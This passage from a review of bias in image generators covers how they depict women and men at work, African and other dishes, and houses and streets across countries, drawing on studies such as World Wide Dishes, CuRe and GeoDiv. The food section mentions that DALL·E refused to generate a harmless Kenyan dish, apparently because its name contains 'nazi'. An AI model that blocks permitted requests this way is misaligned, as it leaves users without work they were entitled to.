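Balestri also used DeepFace, so some of the people counted as men in GPT's images may be women. If DeepFace made this mistake as often as it did with Stable Diffusion 2.1, the real share of women for "a person" would be about 70%, though "a human being" would still be almost all men. The differences between those two prompts and between the two companies are therefore more reliable than GPT's overall figure.

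DeepFace classified 95.9% of Gemini's figures and 96.9% of GPT's as white. Both generators also tended to depict young adults, with an average estimated age of 26.5 for Gemini and 31.7 for GPT.

These results suggest that image generators don't all treat men as the default. When the prompt is vague, OpenAI's recent systems usually draw men, while Gemini usually draws women. A generator that draws many women can still reproduce stereotypes. Stable Diffusion XL drew mostly women when asked for a person, but none when asked for a competent person.

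### Doing the job and posing for the camera

Weinmann and colleagues compared how men and women appeared in their other 768 pictures, half of "a man" and half of "a woman". They measured three features that earlier research had linked to low status or to a focus on women's bodies.

- Men's faces filled 13% of the picture on average and women's 10%. DALL·E and Midjourney both showed this difference, but Stable Diffusion did not. A smaller face usually leaves more room for the body.
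- Women smiled more broadly. The team had planned only to record whether each person smiled, but everyone from DALL·E did and almost nobody from Midjourney did. They measured the curve of the lips instead, which averaged 16.6 degrees for smiling women and 14.0 for smiling men.
- Women tilted their heads sideways by 7.7 degrees on average, and men by 5.6. The difference was large in DALL·E, small in Stable Diffusion and absent in Midjourney.

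These differences are not sexualisation in the sense used for the NSFW scores, because the team did not code clothing. A two-degree difference in head tilt is hard to notice in a single picture, but it could matter more when repeated across millions.

Chakraborty, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a user tries to avoid the stereotype by asking for a woman in a particular job. In *Strike a POSE*, they tested four open generators on 20 jobs, with prompts such as "A realistic photograph of a woman working as a firefighter". For each image of a woman, they made a matching image of a man from the same seed, changing only the gender word. The generators drew the requested gender almost every time, so counting the women and men would not have revealed a problem. But the images typically showed the men working and the women posing. In the paper's examples, a male vet examines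 a dog and a male cashier rings up items, while the women in the same jobs smile or pose for the camera.

To measure this, the team had a vision-language model (a program that answers questions about pictures) describe each person's activity, gaze, posture, clothes and objects. They told it to write "the person" and never to guess gender or attractiveness. They turned the descriptions into a fixed list of features before comparing women with men, so that they could not pick the features that happened to differ. The program then checked every picture for every feature. The person's gender was still visible in the pictures and might have influenced the program's answers, so the team also used separate software to locate hands and objects.

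They also separated the effect of the job from the way a generator draws women in general:

effect of the job = gap between women and men with the job named − gap with no job named

Suppose 60% of women and 40% of men look at the camera when the prompt names no job, a gap of 20 points. If 80% of female firefighters and 30% of male firefighters do, the gap is 50 points, so naming the job has added 30. In the actual data, women and men differed in posture only when the prompt named a job, and the difference was larger for jobs that few women do. In better-paid jobs, the generators also made women look younger relative to men.

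The team combined activity, gaze, posture, framing and objects into a score for how closely a picture matched the way the generator usually depicts women. The average difference between a woman and her matching man was 0.42 standard deviations for Stable Diffusion 2.0, 0.56 for FLUX.1, 0.61 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 0.83 for PixArt-Σ. The newer Stable Diffusion was again no better than the older one. The score leaves out clothes, which the team analysed in a separate group with facial expression and jewellery.

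The problem was fairly easy to reduce. A generator fixes a picture's layout in its first few denoising steps and adds detail later, so Chakraborty and colleagues had it average its predictions for "man" and "woman" during the early steps, then follow only the requested gender. Pictures of men and women therefore start from a layout that suits either. This removed 79% to 97% of the difference in the score, kept the requested gender in at least 95% of pictures, and took about 1.2 times as much computation. Starting with one gender and switching to the other worked much less well, because in the worst case only about half of the pictures showed the requested gender.

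Among these audits of newer models, *Strike a POSE* has the most detailed data on pose and clothing. Balestri noticed that women often wore visible make-up, but did not count how many. Other researchers have measured sexualisation directly, but with prompts that don't mention jobs. Dinkar and colleagues had people rate images generated from descriptions of appearance, and *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) tests for hypersexualisation using prompts about people holding, riding or standing next to 35 everyday things, such as a pizza or an elephant. There is therefore much weaker evidence that generators sexualise female assistants and flight attendants in particular than that they draw those workers as women.

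### Do generators amplify bias?

Many audits conclude that image generators exaggerate the gender imbalances of real workplaces. Girrbach and colleagues tested this for 365 jobs using American labour statistics. The five generators exaggerated the male majority in 79% to 88% of jobs that mostly employ men, but exaggerated the female majority in only 41% to 63% of jobs that mostly employ women. If generators simply amplified existing imbalances, the two ranges should be similar. The results look more like a general tendency to add men, which increases the imbalance in some jobs and reduces it in others.

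Seshadri and colleagues offer a different explanation, which is that training captions don't match test prompts. Images of engineers are an example. The workforce figure comes from Gupta and Brown, and the other three figures come from Seshadri and colleagues.

| Engineers | Share of women |
|---|---|
| US workforce, 2023 | 16% |
| All training pictures with "engineer" in the caption | 25% |
| Training pictures whose captions do not mention gender | 10% |
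| Generated pictures | 10% |

The generator seems to have cut the share of women by more than half when its pictures are compared with all the training pictures, but the share is the same when they are compared only with those whose captions didn't mention gender.

Captions can also use a word in a different sense than prompts do. Many training captions with "president" referred to the heads of companies or charities, whereas Stable Diffusion depicted "a president" as a head of state, often an American one. When Seshadri and colleagues picked captions that resembled the prompts, they mostly got heads of state too, so part of the measured amplification had come from comparing two different jobs.

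Their reply is convincing for the versions they studied, but they left out jobs in which the majority gender differed between the training data and the output. Their formula can't describe such cases. If 60% of the training pictures show women and 40% of the generated ones do, both are 10 points from parity, so the formula gives an amplification of zero even though the majority has reversed.

The reply also concerns only the training data. Stable Diffusion 1.4 may match the share of women in its training pictures of engineers and still show a smaller share than American companies employ.

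Nobody outside the company can repeat the analysis for Stable Diffusion XL, because its developers did not disclose the training data. XL drew every cook as a man, while version 1.5 drew 55% of cooks as men. XL could have learned this from new training images, or it could be amplifying a smaller majority of men in the data.

An experiment with a simpler program shows how real amplification can arise. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, trained a neural network to judge whether a group of faces looked more sad or more happy. When they gave it correct labels, with a few switched so that 53% were "more sad", the network reproduced the 3-point bias exactly. When they gave it random labels in the same proportion, it labelled every group "more sad". Because the pictures then gave no clue to the label, the network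 could do no better than always choose the more common one.

The word "engineer" also gives little clue to a person's gender. But an image generator samples at random rather than always producing the most likely answer, so if 10% of the relevant training pictures show women, 10% of its pictures can too. This may be why Stable Diffusion 1.4 mostly copied the imbalance in its data. Settings that push pictures towards what is most typical of the prompt would make a generator behave more like Glickman and Sharot's network, and could explain some of the remaining amplification.

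### What the pictures do to viewers

Glickman and Sharot tested whether people pick up such biases from AI. They began with 50 volunteers, who saw groups of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Half of the groups were sadder, but the volunteers answered "more sad" 53% of the time. A network trained on their answers gave that answer 65% of the time.

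New volunteers then did the task with this network. In each round they gave an answer, saw the network's answer and could change their own. Before working with the network, they had chosen "more sad" 49.9% of the time. They gradually adopted its bias, choosing "more sad" in 56.3% of their first answers, given before they saw the network's, and in 61.4% by the last block of trials.

Volunteers who saw other people's answers instead did not become more biased. When the researchers presented the network's answers as those of a person, the volunteers' bias grew, but by less. This suggests that people learned from the network partly because its bias was larger and partly because they knew it was an AI.

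For a test closer to everyday life, Glickman and Sharot asked Stable Diffusion for headshots of financial managers. About 85% of the pictures showed white men. They then showed 100 people sets of six faces, with one man and one woman from each of three groups (white, Black and Asian), and asked them to pick the person most likely to be a financial manager. The participants chose the white man about 32% of the time, already almost twice the one in six expected by chance.

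Next, the participants looked at the Stable Diffusion pictures, three at a time for 1.5 seconds, roughly as someone might while scrolling through social media. When they repeated the task, they chose the white man about 38% of the time. A control group that looked at abstract fractal patterns instead showed no significant increase.

The rise of six percentage points is modest, but it followed very brief exposure, and the comparison with fractals makes it unlikely that repeating the task caused it. The experiment is good evidence that skewed pictures can change who people think of as a manager, at least briefly, but it doesn't show how long the change lasts or whether it would affect a real decision such as hiring. The participants also knew that the pictures were meant to show financial managers, so some may have treated them as information about the job or guessed what the researchers expected.

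The experiment compared the AI headshots with fractals, which differ from them in every respect, so it can't show that the effect is specific to AI pictures. Ordinary photographs with 85% white men might have had the same effect. The experiment also can't separate the effect of gender from that of race, since the pictures over-represented white men.

The experiment provides even less evidence about sexualised images. The participants saw headshots, mostly of men, and answered a question about who fits a job. They did not see women in revealing clothes, and the researchers did not ask how competent or worthy of respect a woman seemed. A sexualised picture could lower people's opinion of female flight attendants without changing their estimate of how many there are. To test that, researchers would have to show one group female flight attendants in ordinary uniforms and another group the same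 number in revealing ones, then compare how the groups rated real flight attendants.

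## Food: African dishes in clay bowls and the "standard breakfast"

Pictures of food rarely need people in them, so researchers can use them to study how image generators depict places without having to code anyone's gender or dress. The most detailed study is World Wide Dishes. Magomere, Ishida and colleagues (2024) report in *The World Wide Recipe* that three generators got most African dishes wrong and often put them in rough clay bowls, but drew American dishes correctly far more often.

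### Dishes and reviews from the people who eat them

In April and May 2024, Magomere and colleagues asked people around the world to describe dishes from their own cultures. They built a website that worked on slow mobile connections and spread the link through mailing lists, WhatsApp groups and local volunteers. The 201 contributors entered 765 dishes from 106 countries, with names in 131 languages. They listed the ingredients, when people eat the dish and which utensils they use, and some added a photograph. The researchers treated the contributors as experts on their own food and did not check their qualifications. About two-thirds of the dishes come from Africa.

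Many of these dishes are missing from the web sources that researchers usually rely on. World Cuisines, a dataset built from Wikipedia and its image archive, had no match for 462 of the 765 dishes, although differences in spelling may have hidden some matches. The dataset has ten entries for Italian stuffed pasta but only one for "pottage", which in Nigeria is a category of dishes, like soup. The picture for that entry shows potato pottage with truffle.

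For the image test, the researchers chose 30 dishes each from Algeria, Cameroon, Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and the United States, and generated images of them with DALL·E 2, DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2.1. The prompt gave the country and the local name of the dish, and asked for a photograph of the food served and ready to eat. They did not try to improve the wording, because they wanted the results a casual user would get.

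Fifty-two volunteers from the six countries then completed 6,672 reviews of the pictures. They judged whether each picture showed food, whether it showed the right dish, and whether the plate, utensils and setting were suitable. They could also mark a picture as disturbing, using their own definition of the word.

| Country | Correct dish, DALL·E 2 | Correct dish, DALL·E 3 | Correct dish, Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Called disturbing, average of all three |
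|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 18.0% | 15.6% | 4.4% | 31.5% |
| Cameroon | 19.0% | 14.6% | 3.0% | 10.5% |
| Kenya | 22.8% | 39.3% | 16.2% | 8.1% |
| Algeria | 5.1% | 28.8% | 9.5% | 6.8% |
| South Africa | 31.9% | 54.1% | 16.4% | 4.6% |
| United States | 76.9% | 83.2% | 41.6% | 3.1% |

DALL·E 3 did better than DALL·E 2 for four of the countries but slightly worse for Nigeria and Cameroon. Stable Diffusion failed on most American dishes too. For Algerian dishes, only 42.2% of its pictures showed any food, even though the prompt asked for it.

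The 31.5% figure for Nigeria is less reliable than it looks. Only four people reviewed the Nigerian pictures, about 300 each on average, so one reviewer who found everything disturbing could have produced a rate of 25%. The Nigerian reviewers also scored DALL·E 3's pictures at 58.9% for clarity, while every other group scored them at 84% or higher. The sharpness of a generator's pictures should hardly depend on the country in the prompt, so these four people were probably stricter than the other reviewers. At the other end of the table, the difference between South Africa and the United States is too small to mean much.

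The gap in accuracy is much better evidence, because leniency among the American reviewers can't explain it. They gave Stable Diffusion the lowest clarity score of any group (34.8%), but accepted its dishes as correct at more than twice the rate of any African group.

### Clay bowls and "African" patterns

Reviewers noticed that all three generators put many African dishes in clay bowls, whether or not the dishes belonged in them. Bowls and plates for Cameroon, Nigeria and South Africa often had a generic "African" pattern with no cultural meaning. Magomere and colleagues argue that such crockery presents the continent as "frozen in time". The patterns on Algerian plates were more accurate. They resembled traditional Amazigh (Berber) and Moorish designs, which are common across North Africa though not specific to Algeria.

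Nearly all the American food appeared on a wooden board, plate or table. The American reviewers did not regard this as a stereotype, perhaps because a wooden board suggests a fashionable restaurant more than poverty or the past.

The researchers did not publish a count of the clay bowls that reviewers saw. They asked LLaVA, a vision-language model, to choose the material of each plate from a list, and its most common answer for every continent was "ceramic". This is consistent with the reviewers' comments, because the list also included "clay" and LLaVA could have chosen either word for a clay bowl. The finding therefore rests on reviewers' comments and selected examples, which show that the pattern exists but not how common it is.

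A second automated test gave a stranger result. The researchers used CLIP to compare each picture with flattering words such as "fine dining" and unflattering ones such as "greasy". Pictures of African and North American food both came out as unflattering, although reviewers had mostly approved of the American ones. American fast food might account for some of this, but the published formula also appears to contain an error. It gives similarity to the unflattering words a minus sign and then subtracts the result:

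score = average similarity to flattering words − (−average similarity to unflattering words)

The two minus signs cancel, so a picture gains points for looking greasy. If the software followed this formula, the score can't separate appetising food from unappetising food. The reviewers' judgements are better evidence than the score.

### Three kinds of failure

Sometimes the generators had not learned a dish and showed an ingredient instead of the meal. They produced raw okra for *ila alasepo*, a Nigerian okra soup, and one picture for *mashonza*, a South African stew of mopane worms, showed a bowl of worms. Often they produced a generic soup or stew with assorted vegetables instead. Algerian reviewers saw mostly vegetarian food, which leaves out much of what Algerians eat.

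A generator can also draw a recognisable dish in a stereotyped setting. One picture showed *adalu*, a Nigerian pottage of beans and maize, in a rusted bowl. The complaint was that the bowl made the food look unappetising and was nothing like how Nigerians serve it today. The same rustic crockery appeared with very different dishes, which makes this an example of cultural flattening.

When the prompt names no place, the food tends to be Western. In *Back to the Communities* (2025), a request for a "standard breakfast" almost always returned North American bacon and eggs. Such a picture can accurately show an American breakfast, but it wrongly presents one region's breakfast as the standard. World Wide Dishes could not detect this Western default because all its dish prompts named a country.

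Some requests produced no picture. DALL·E refused to generate *maharagwe ya nazi*, a dish of kidney beans in coconut milk from Kenya and Tanzania, presumably because its name contains "nazi", the Swahili word for coconut. It also generated no images of dishes from Sudan or Eritrea.

### How CuRe measures what a generator has learned

Reviews by local people are slow and expensive to collect. Rege, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *CuRe*, tried to replace them with a measure of how much help a generator needs before it draws something correctly. They took 300 cultural items from Wikimedia, including 50 foods (dumplings, flatbreads, fried dough, noodle dishes and rice dishes), and added information to the prompt in steps. For *banku*, a dumpling from Ghana, the prompts were:

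- "An image of banku"
- "An image of banku, from Ghana"
- "An image of banku, a type of dumpling"
- "An image of banku, a type of dumpling from Ghana"

In one example, the dish's name alone produced an image of a bank, and adding "Ghana" produced a man. Adding both "Ghana" and "dumpling" produced a dumpling, but a Ghanaian would see it as generic.

The researchers turned this idea into three types of score. The first compares pictures made from the name alone with pictures made from the category alone, such as "An image of a dumpling". Pierogi, the Polish dumplings, scored 0.83 and banku 0.49. A variant measures how much the extra information helps:

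change = 0.5 + similarity(name and category) − similarity(name)

If adding "a type of dumpling" to the prompt makes no difference, the result is 0.5. If it raises the similarity from 0.49 to, say, 0.79, the result is 0.8, which suggests the generator had not connected the name with dumplings. The alignment score uses a model like CLIP to check how well the picture from the name alone matches both the name and a description such as "dumpling from Ghana". The diversity score measures how much the pictures from all four prompts differ. A low diversity score means the extra words changed little, so the generator had probably already learned the item.

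The similarity score is easier to compute because it needs no real photographs, but the wrong picture can score well. A generic dumpling gets a high score because it closely resembles other generated dumplings, even if no Ghanaian would recognise it as banku.

To test the scores, Rege and colleagues had people rate pictures of items from their own countries, with three raters for each item and generator. The scores agreed only modestly with the ratings, with rank correlations of at most about 0.45, where 1 is perfect agreement. The ratings were also noisy. Two Venezuelans noticed that a picture meant to show *pabellón criollo*, a local dish, showed a pavilion instead, but one gave it 1 out of 5 for how well it represented their country and the other gave it 5.

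Across all 300 items, which include buildings, clothes and famous people as well as food, CuRe's raters found a smaller gap between regions than World Wide Dishes did. For the generator FLUX.1, North American items averaged 3.29 out of 5 for how likely people were to find them in their country, compared with 2.83 for African items and 2.77 for European ones. The choice of items probably explains much of the difference between the two studies. CuRe left out countries with fewer than four Wikimedia pictures in a category, which excluded some of the least photographed items, while World Wide Dishes deliberately looked for them.

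### Meals from newer generators

Malakouti, Gong and Kovashka (2025), in *Culture in Action*, tested newer products, including OpenAI's GPT-Image-1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. They requested photographs of 576 activities in 16 countries, from greetings and weddings to eating at home or in a restaurant. Language models listed the details each scene should contain, and people who checked a sample of the lists accepted about 90% of the details as correct. The researchers then measured what share of the listed details appeared in the pictures. Averaged over all activities, Gemini's pictures contained 40% of the expected details for countries in the Global North and 35% for those in the Global South. The figures for GPT-Image-1 were 36% and 30%.

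Eating was among the activities the generators drew best, but the scenes still contained clichés. To measure these, the researchers took a list of stereotypes for each country and calculated how much more strongly each appeared in the generated pictures than in real photographs.

| Country | Most exaggerated elements in scenes of eating |
|---|---|
| Brazil | Rainforest backgrounds, too many Brazilian flags, favelas |
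| China | Red lanterns, oversized calligraphy scrolls, chopsticks in every scene |
| France | Chandeliers, baguettes, croissants |

A language model had proposed the stereotypes in advance, so the method could find only those on that list. The method's scores also correlated weakly with people's ratings of exaggeration (0.36 for the Global South and 0.16 for the Global North). The raters did not agree closely with one another either (0.31 and 0.39).

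Malakouti and colleagues also tested a simplified version of CuRe's alignment score and found a correlation of only 0.10 with people's ratings of how faithful the pictures were. They found that scores of this general type tend to rise when a picture contains more stereotypes, which is a serious weakness in a measure of cultural accuracy. Red lanterns, for example, make a picture easier for the software to recognise as Chinese.

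The most recent example is a single picture from *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), which asked OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 for a recipe poster for spicy crawfish, with headings in English, Chinese, Japanese and Korean. The poster was polished, with numbered cooking steps and an appetising dish, though the small, dense text remained a weak point. It shows how far image quality has come since Stable Diffusion 2.1 failed to produce food for most Algerian prompts. But it does not test for the Western default or the use of clay bowls, because the prompt specified the dish, the lighting and the background, and nobody checked the recipe or the picture for cultural accuracy.

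### Does rarity in the training data explain the pattern?

Rarity is an obvious explanation, because a generator can hardly draw a dish that seldom or never appeared in its training data. Rege and colleagues tested this by counting how often the name of each of their 50 foods appeared in the training captions for Stable Diffusion 1.5. They compared the counts with people's ratings of how likely a picture was to show the named food. The rank correlation was 0.59 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 0.55 for version 3.5 and 0.38 for FLUX.1. The training data for the last two are not public, so the researchers used the older model's captions for them as well.

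With only 50 foods, the 95% confidence interval for the 0.59 correlation runs from about 0.37 to 0.75. The link is therefore well supported, but it accounts for only about a third of the variation in the rankings (0.59² = 0.35). Some of the rest is noise from having three raters per picture. The link was much stronger for food than for art (0.04) or architecture (0.10), where most names were so rare that the counts barely distinguished them.

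The rarity of African dishes in the captioned training pictures could explain the raw okra, the bank drawn for banku, and much of the gap between American and African dishes. The bacon and eggs probably appear because North American breakfasts are abundant in those pictures.

Image generators can also draw well-known dishes badly. When Stable Diffusion 3.5 drew chicken biryani, raters gave it 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1 for how well it represented their country. Omurice, a Japanese omelette with rice, got 0.83. Biryani has many regional versions, and a picture that blends them might look wrong to everyone.

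Rarity explains even less about the settings. France is one of the most photographed countries, yet pictures of its meals still included chandeliers and baguettes. CuRe's raters also scored how stereotypical the pictures were, from 1 to 5. For the Global North, the average rose from 1.65 with Stable Diffusion 1.5 to 1.86 with the newer FLUX.1, while for the Global South it fell from 2.02 to 1.82. The changes are small and the averages cover all 300 items, but if stereotypes came mainly from a lack of data, pictures of the well-documented North should not have become more stereotyped as training sets grew.

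The clay bowls more likely come from photographs with a country's name in the caption. As with "Latina", the country's name probably appears less often on everyday pictures than on commercial ones. A travel site that captions a dish "Nigerian food" may prefer a clay bowl because it looks traditional to foreign readers. Rege and colleagues cite an analysis of one large photo collection in which tourists took about 47% of the pictures from underrepresented countries. A generator could learn to associate the soup with the name of the dish and the clay bowl with the word "Nigeria". In that case, training on more pictures of Nigerian food would make the bowls more accurate only if the pictures showed ordinary meals.

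Researchers could easily test this explanation by requesting the same dish with and without the country's name and counting the clay bowls in each set. World Wide Dishes named the country in every dish prompt, so its wording may have made clay bowls more likely. CuRe generated pictures both ways, but its raters judged stereotypes only in those made without the country's name.

Prompt revision can also add clichés. *Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities* (Alsudais, 2025) examined pictures of everyday activities, including cooking a meal, by DALL·E 3 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. When one of the two models rewrote prompts, it inserted the word "traditional" for 50.3% of the pictures that showed traditional clothing and 16.6% of the others. Revision can also add specific dishes. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*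 (2026) found paella in revised prompts for Spain and fondue in those for Switzerland. Revision may have contributed to DALL·E 3's clay bowls, but it can't fully explain them, because Stable Diffusion 2.1 also produced them and does not rewrite prompts.

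## Cities, streets and houses

Like generated meals, generated houses and streets tend to look North American when the prompt names no country, and to repeat a few clichés when it names one. Buildings also show how rich or poor a place is, so researchers have used them to find out which countries the generators depict as poor.

### Midjourney's houses and streets in 2023

In October 2023 the news site Rest of World published Victoria Turk's *How AI reduces the world to stereotypes*, an analysis of 3,000 Midjourney pictures. They covered five subjects (a person, a woman, a house, a street and a plate of food) in China, India, Indonesia, Mexico, Nigeria and the United States, with 100 for each combination of subject and country.

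Most of the Nigerian houses looked run-down, with peeling paint or broken materials. Mexican houses were blocky and painted bright yellow, blue or coral. Most Indonesian houses were steep A-frames among palm trees, and some Indian ones looked more like Hindu temples than homes. The American houses were also a cliché, gothic timber buildings that looked haunted.

The prompts for street scenes named each country's capital. Almost all the pictures of Beijing included red paper lanterns. Pictures of New Delhi commonly showed air pollution and rubbish in the streets, and one seemed to show a riot. Pictures of Jakarta often had modern skyscrapers in the background, although the same generator put most Indonesian houses among palm trees. The generator had evidently learned what a modern Indonesian city looks like, but it didn't depict one when the prompt said "Indonesia".

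Naming a city instead of a continent can also change the result. According to ArchDaily, Midjourney's pictures of "African architecture" probably reflected oversimplified captions on the web, but "architecture of Nairobi in the 2050s" produced avenues lined with skyscrapers. The date may have mattered as much as the city, since it makes the prompt futuristic.

A hundred pictures per prompt are enough to show patterns this strong. But Rest of World gave exact counts mainly for people, such as the 99 Mexicans in 100 who wore a sombrero or similar hat, and used only words like "most" for houses and streets. Some of the oddities may also come from Midjourney's tendency to produce fantasy images, since several of the houses seemed to defy physics. Every prompt named a place, so the analysis shows cultural flattening but not what Midjourney draws when no place is named.

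### What people in 27 countries recognised

Basu, Babu and Pruthi (2023), in *Inspecting the Geographical Representativeness of Images from Text-to-Image Models*, tested what generators draw when a prompt names no country. They asked 540 people in 27 countries how well generated pictures matched their own surroundings, on a scale from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("to a great extent"). The pictures, made with DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion, showed ten common things, including a house, a city, a road and a kitchen. Half of the prompts named no country, as in "high definition image of a house". The other half asked for a "typical" house, city or other item in the participant's country. Trick questions, such as one about apples with a picture of mangoes, were used to screen out careless participants.

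The average score was 2.39 without a country name and 3.49 with one. Naming the country helped DALL·E 2 (from 2.34 to 3.78) more than Stable Diffusion (from 2.44 to 3.19).

| Participants' country | No country in the prompt | Country in the prompt | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 3.35 | 3.54 | 0.19 |
| India | 3.24 | 3.74 | 0.50 |
| Canada | 2.82 | 3.62 | 0.80 |
| South Africa | 2.74 | 3.25 | 0.51 |
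| United Kingdom | 2.65 | 3.82 | 1.17 |
| Germany | 2.26 | 3.64 | 1.38 |
| Japan | 1.95 | 3.55 | 1.60 |
| Greece | 1.94 | 3.43 | 1.49 |

When prompts named no country, only the United States and India scored above 3. Every European country scored lower than South Africa and Brazil, so the default in this study was American rather than broadly Western. The scores did not correlate with national income per head (−0.03) but correlated fairly strongly with population (0.64). Basu and colleagues tentatively attribute the link with population to the number of training pictures from populous countries.

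India's high score might also mean that Indian participants rated more generously. This would affect the gains less, because the same people rated both sets of pictures. The gains also suggest that the default fits the United States best, with India and South Africa some way behind. But part of the gain may have come from the word "typical", which appeared only in the prompts with a country name.

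DALL·E 2's default houses averaged 3.95 among participants in the United States and Canada and 2.09 among those elsewhere. Each participant saw only two of these houses, so the exact averages depend heavily on which houses DALL·E 2 happened to generate.

The survey has little data on Africa. The researchers tried to recruit people in 88 countries, but only two Nigerians and three Kenyans responded, and South Africa was the only African country with enough participants to include.

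### Asking for an African mansion

In *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale*, Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) tried to correct stereotyped houses by changing the prompts they gave Stable Diffusion. When they asked for "a photo of an African man and his fancy house", it still drew a simple hut or a broken structure. Replacing "fancy house" with "mansion" made no difference. When they asked for a wealthy African man and his house, the man wore a suit but the house stayed the same. A Google image search for an African man and his mansion did return a man in opulent African clothes in front of an ornate house, so such pictures existed on the web.

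DALL·E had similar problems. It drew simpler, more worn houses beside an African man than beside an American man. When both men were in the same picture, it drew an American house in good condition.

These results are examples rather than counts. They show that the correction can fail, but not how often it does.

Bianchi and colleagues tested which region Stable Diffusion defaults to when a prompt names no place. They generated 100 pictures of each household object, then used CLIP to check whether each picture was closest to the model's own North American, Asian or African version of that object. The North American version was closest for all of the backyards, 99% of the front doors and 96% of the kitchens. Europe was not one of the options, so CLIP would probably have matched a German kitchen to North America too. The low scores from European participants in the 2023 survey make it more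 likely that the kitchens looked American.

### How GeoDiv scores a picture

*GeoDiv* (Basu, Singh and colleagues, February 2026), by a team that included two authors of the 2023 survey, replaces most of the human raters with a vision-language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers used prompts such as "a photo of a house in Nigeria" to make 250 pictures of each of ten everyday things in each of 16 countries. They did this with Stable Diffusion 2.1, 3 Medium and 3.5 and with FLUX.1, for a total of 160,000 pictures. Gemini then assessed each one in four ways:

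- It rated the affluence of the whole scene from 1 (impoverished) to 5 (luxury).
- It rated the upkeep of the main object from 1 (severely damaged) to 5 (excellent).
- It answered questions about the object's appearance, such as whether a house has a flat or a sloped roof.
- It answered questions about the background, such as what kind of road is visible and how densely built the area is.

Scores for affluence and upkeep can differ. A Nigerian clay pot on muddy ground scored 1 for affluence but 4 for upkeep, and a dusty Egyptian sports car scored 5 for affluence but 2 for upkeep.

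The researchers also measured variety, meaning how evenly a set of pictures spreads over the possible answers to a question:

variety = (e^H − 1) / (k − 1)

Here k is the number of possible answers and H is the Shannon entropy of the answers, the measure OpenAI used for gender, but with natural logarithms. The score is 0 if every picture gets the same answer and 1 if all answers are equally common. The question about a house's main material, for example, has six possible answers. If half of the houses were brick and half stone, e^H would be 2 and the score would be (2 − 1) / (6 − 1) = 0.2. In Stable Diffusion 3.5's pictures of Egyptian houses, 99% of the houses were stone. If the other 1% were all brick, the score would be about 0.01.

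Real photographs are a more informative benchmark than a perfect score, which would require as many houses of glass and metal as of brick. Basu and colleagues therefore scored GeoDE, a collection of photographs that people in many countries took of their own surroundings. Its variety score was 0.60 for the appearance of objects and 0.42 for backgrounds, compared with averages of 0.44 and 0.31 for the generated pictures.

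### Checking Gemini against people

To check Gemini's answers about appearance and background, the researchers had three people answer each of 240 questions about the pictures. Gemini's answers matched the majority's on 86% of the questions. To check its ratings of affluence and upkeep, they had three people in each of 14 of the 16 countries rate 40 pictures. The average rank correlation between Gemini's ratings and these raters' was 0.76 for affluence and 0.69 for upkeep. The match was closest for Mexico (0.90 and 0.86) and weak for the upkeep of British scenes (0.37).

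No raters were available in Nigeria or Turkey, so nobody from Nigeria checked the Nigerian scores. Rank correlations also show only whether Gemini and the raters ordered the pictures similarly, so the correlation would be just as high if Gemini rated every picture one point too low.

### Which countries look poor

Pictures of India, Nigeria and Colombia had the lowest scores, with averages of 2.31 for affluence and 3.34 for upkeep. Those of Japan, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom had the highest, at 3.53 and 4.30. The road was dirt or gravel in 77% of the pictures of cars in Nigeria and paved in 85% of those in the United States.

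Part of the gap in affluence reflects real differences in income. The averages don't show how much the generators exaggerate that gap, because there is no baseline for how many Nigerian houses should look poor. The lack of variety is better evidence of distortion, since every country has both wealth and poverty, but none of the four generators produced a balanced range from poor to rich.

Newer generators did not show more variety. The average score across all four measures was 0.43 for Stable Diffusion 2.1, 0.37 for version 3 Medium, 0.35 for version 3.5 and 0.32 for FLUX.1. The differences are modest, but Basu and colleagues found the same top and bottom generators with as few as 50 pictures per prompt.

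### Nigerian houses in three generators

The results for "a photo of a house in Nigeria" differed enormously between generators.

| Generator | Affluence | Upkeep | What the houses looked like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 1.74 | 2.02 | Poor, badly kept rural houses |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 2.18 | 3.81 | Well-kept houses on bare earth |
| FLUX.1 | 4.15 | 4.99 | Polished suburban homes |

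FLUX.1 drew much the same house for Nigeria, India, the United Kingdom and the United States, an upscale building of several storeys with a porch, a neat lawn and lush greenery. Basu and colleagues compare the style to a wealthy Western suburb. FLUX.1 seems to have solved the problem that Rest of World found in Midjourney only if the houses are judged by affluence alone. The 250 Nigerian houses also varied very little in upkeep, since their average of 4.99 means that at most three can have scored below 5.

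Stable Diffusion 2.1 depicts Nigerian houses as decaying and rural, while FLUX.1 depicts them as spotless villas. Real photographs in GeoDE show rural, suburban and urban Nigerian houses in many styles and conditions. FLUX.1's images lack the signs of poverty, but they also lack most of what would identify the houses as Nigerian. In the terms used for food, FLUX.1 replaces cultural flattening with a Western default. Many Nigerians might still prefer the villas because they are not demeaning, but neither set would give a Lagos estate agent or a geography teacher a fair picture of the country.

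The older association also persists in FLUX.1. The model usually puts cars on paved roads, but its cars in Nigeria and Egypt were mostly on unpaved ground.

Basu and colleagues also tried a simple remedy for India, whose pictures had some of the lowest affluence scores. They wrote prompts that specified different levels of wealth and made more pictures for the levels that had been rare. Indian raters then assessed the old and new pictures. The variety of affluence rose from 0.56 to 0.94 for Stable Diffusion 2.1, from 0.62 to 0.87 for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium and from 0.52 to 0.88 for FLUX.1.

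This is more encouraging than the failed requests for an African mansion, though those prompts were about Africa and included both a man and his house. A product could automatically rewrite prompts to add such wording. The wording makes the pictures more varied, but a score of 0.94 means that luxury is nearly as common in them as modest living, which isn't true of India or probably of any other country.

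### Beautiful places and poor places

FLUX.1's villas may look Western because generators associate attractive places with the West. In *Hidden Bias in the Machine*, Porikli and Porikli (2025) prompted Stable Diffusion 1.5 for places described favourably, with words such as "beautiful", "rich", "advanced" and "peaceful", and unfavourably, such as a slum or an underdeveloped area. People then labelled the region each picture seemed to show.

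| Region | Favourable descriptions | Unfavourable descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| West | 99% | 33% |
| Africa | 0% | 37% |
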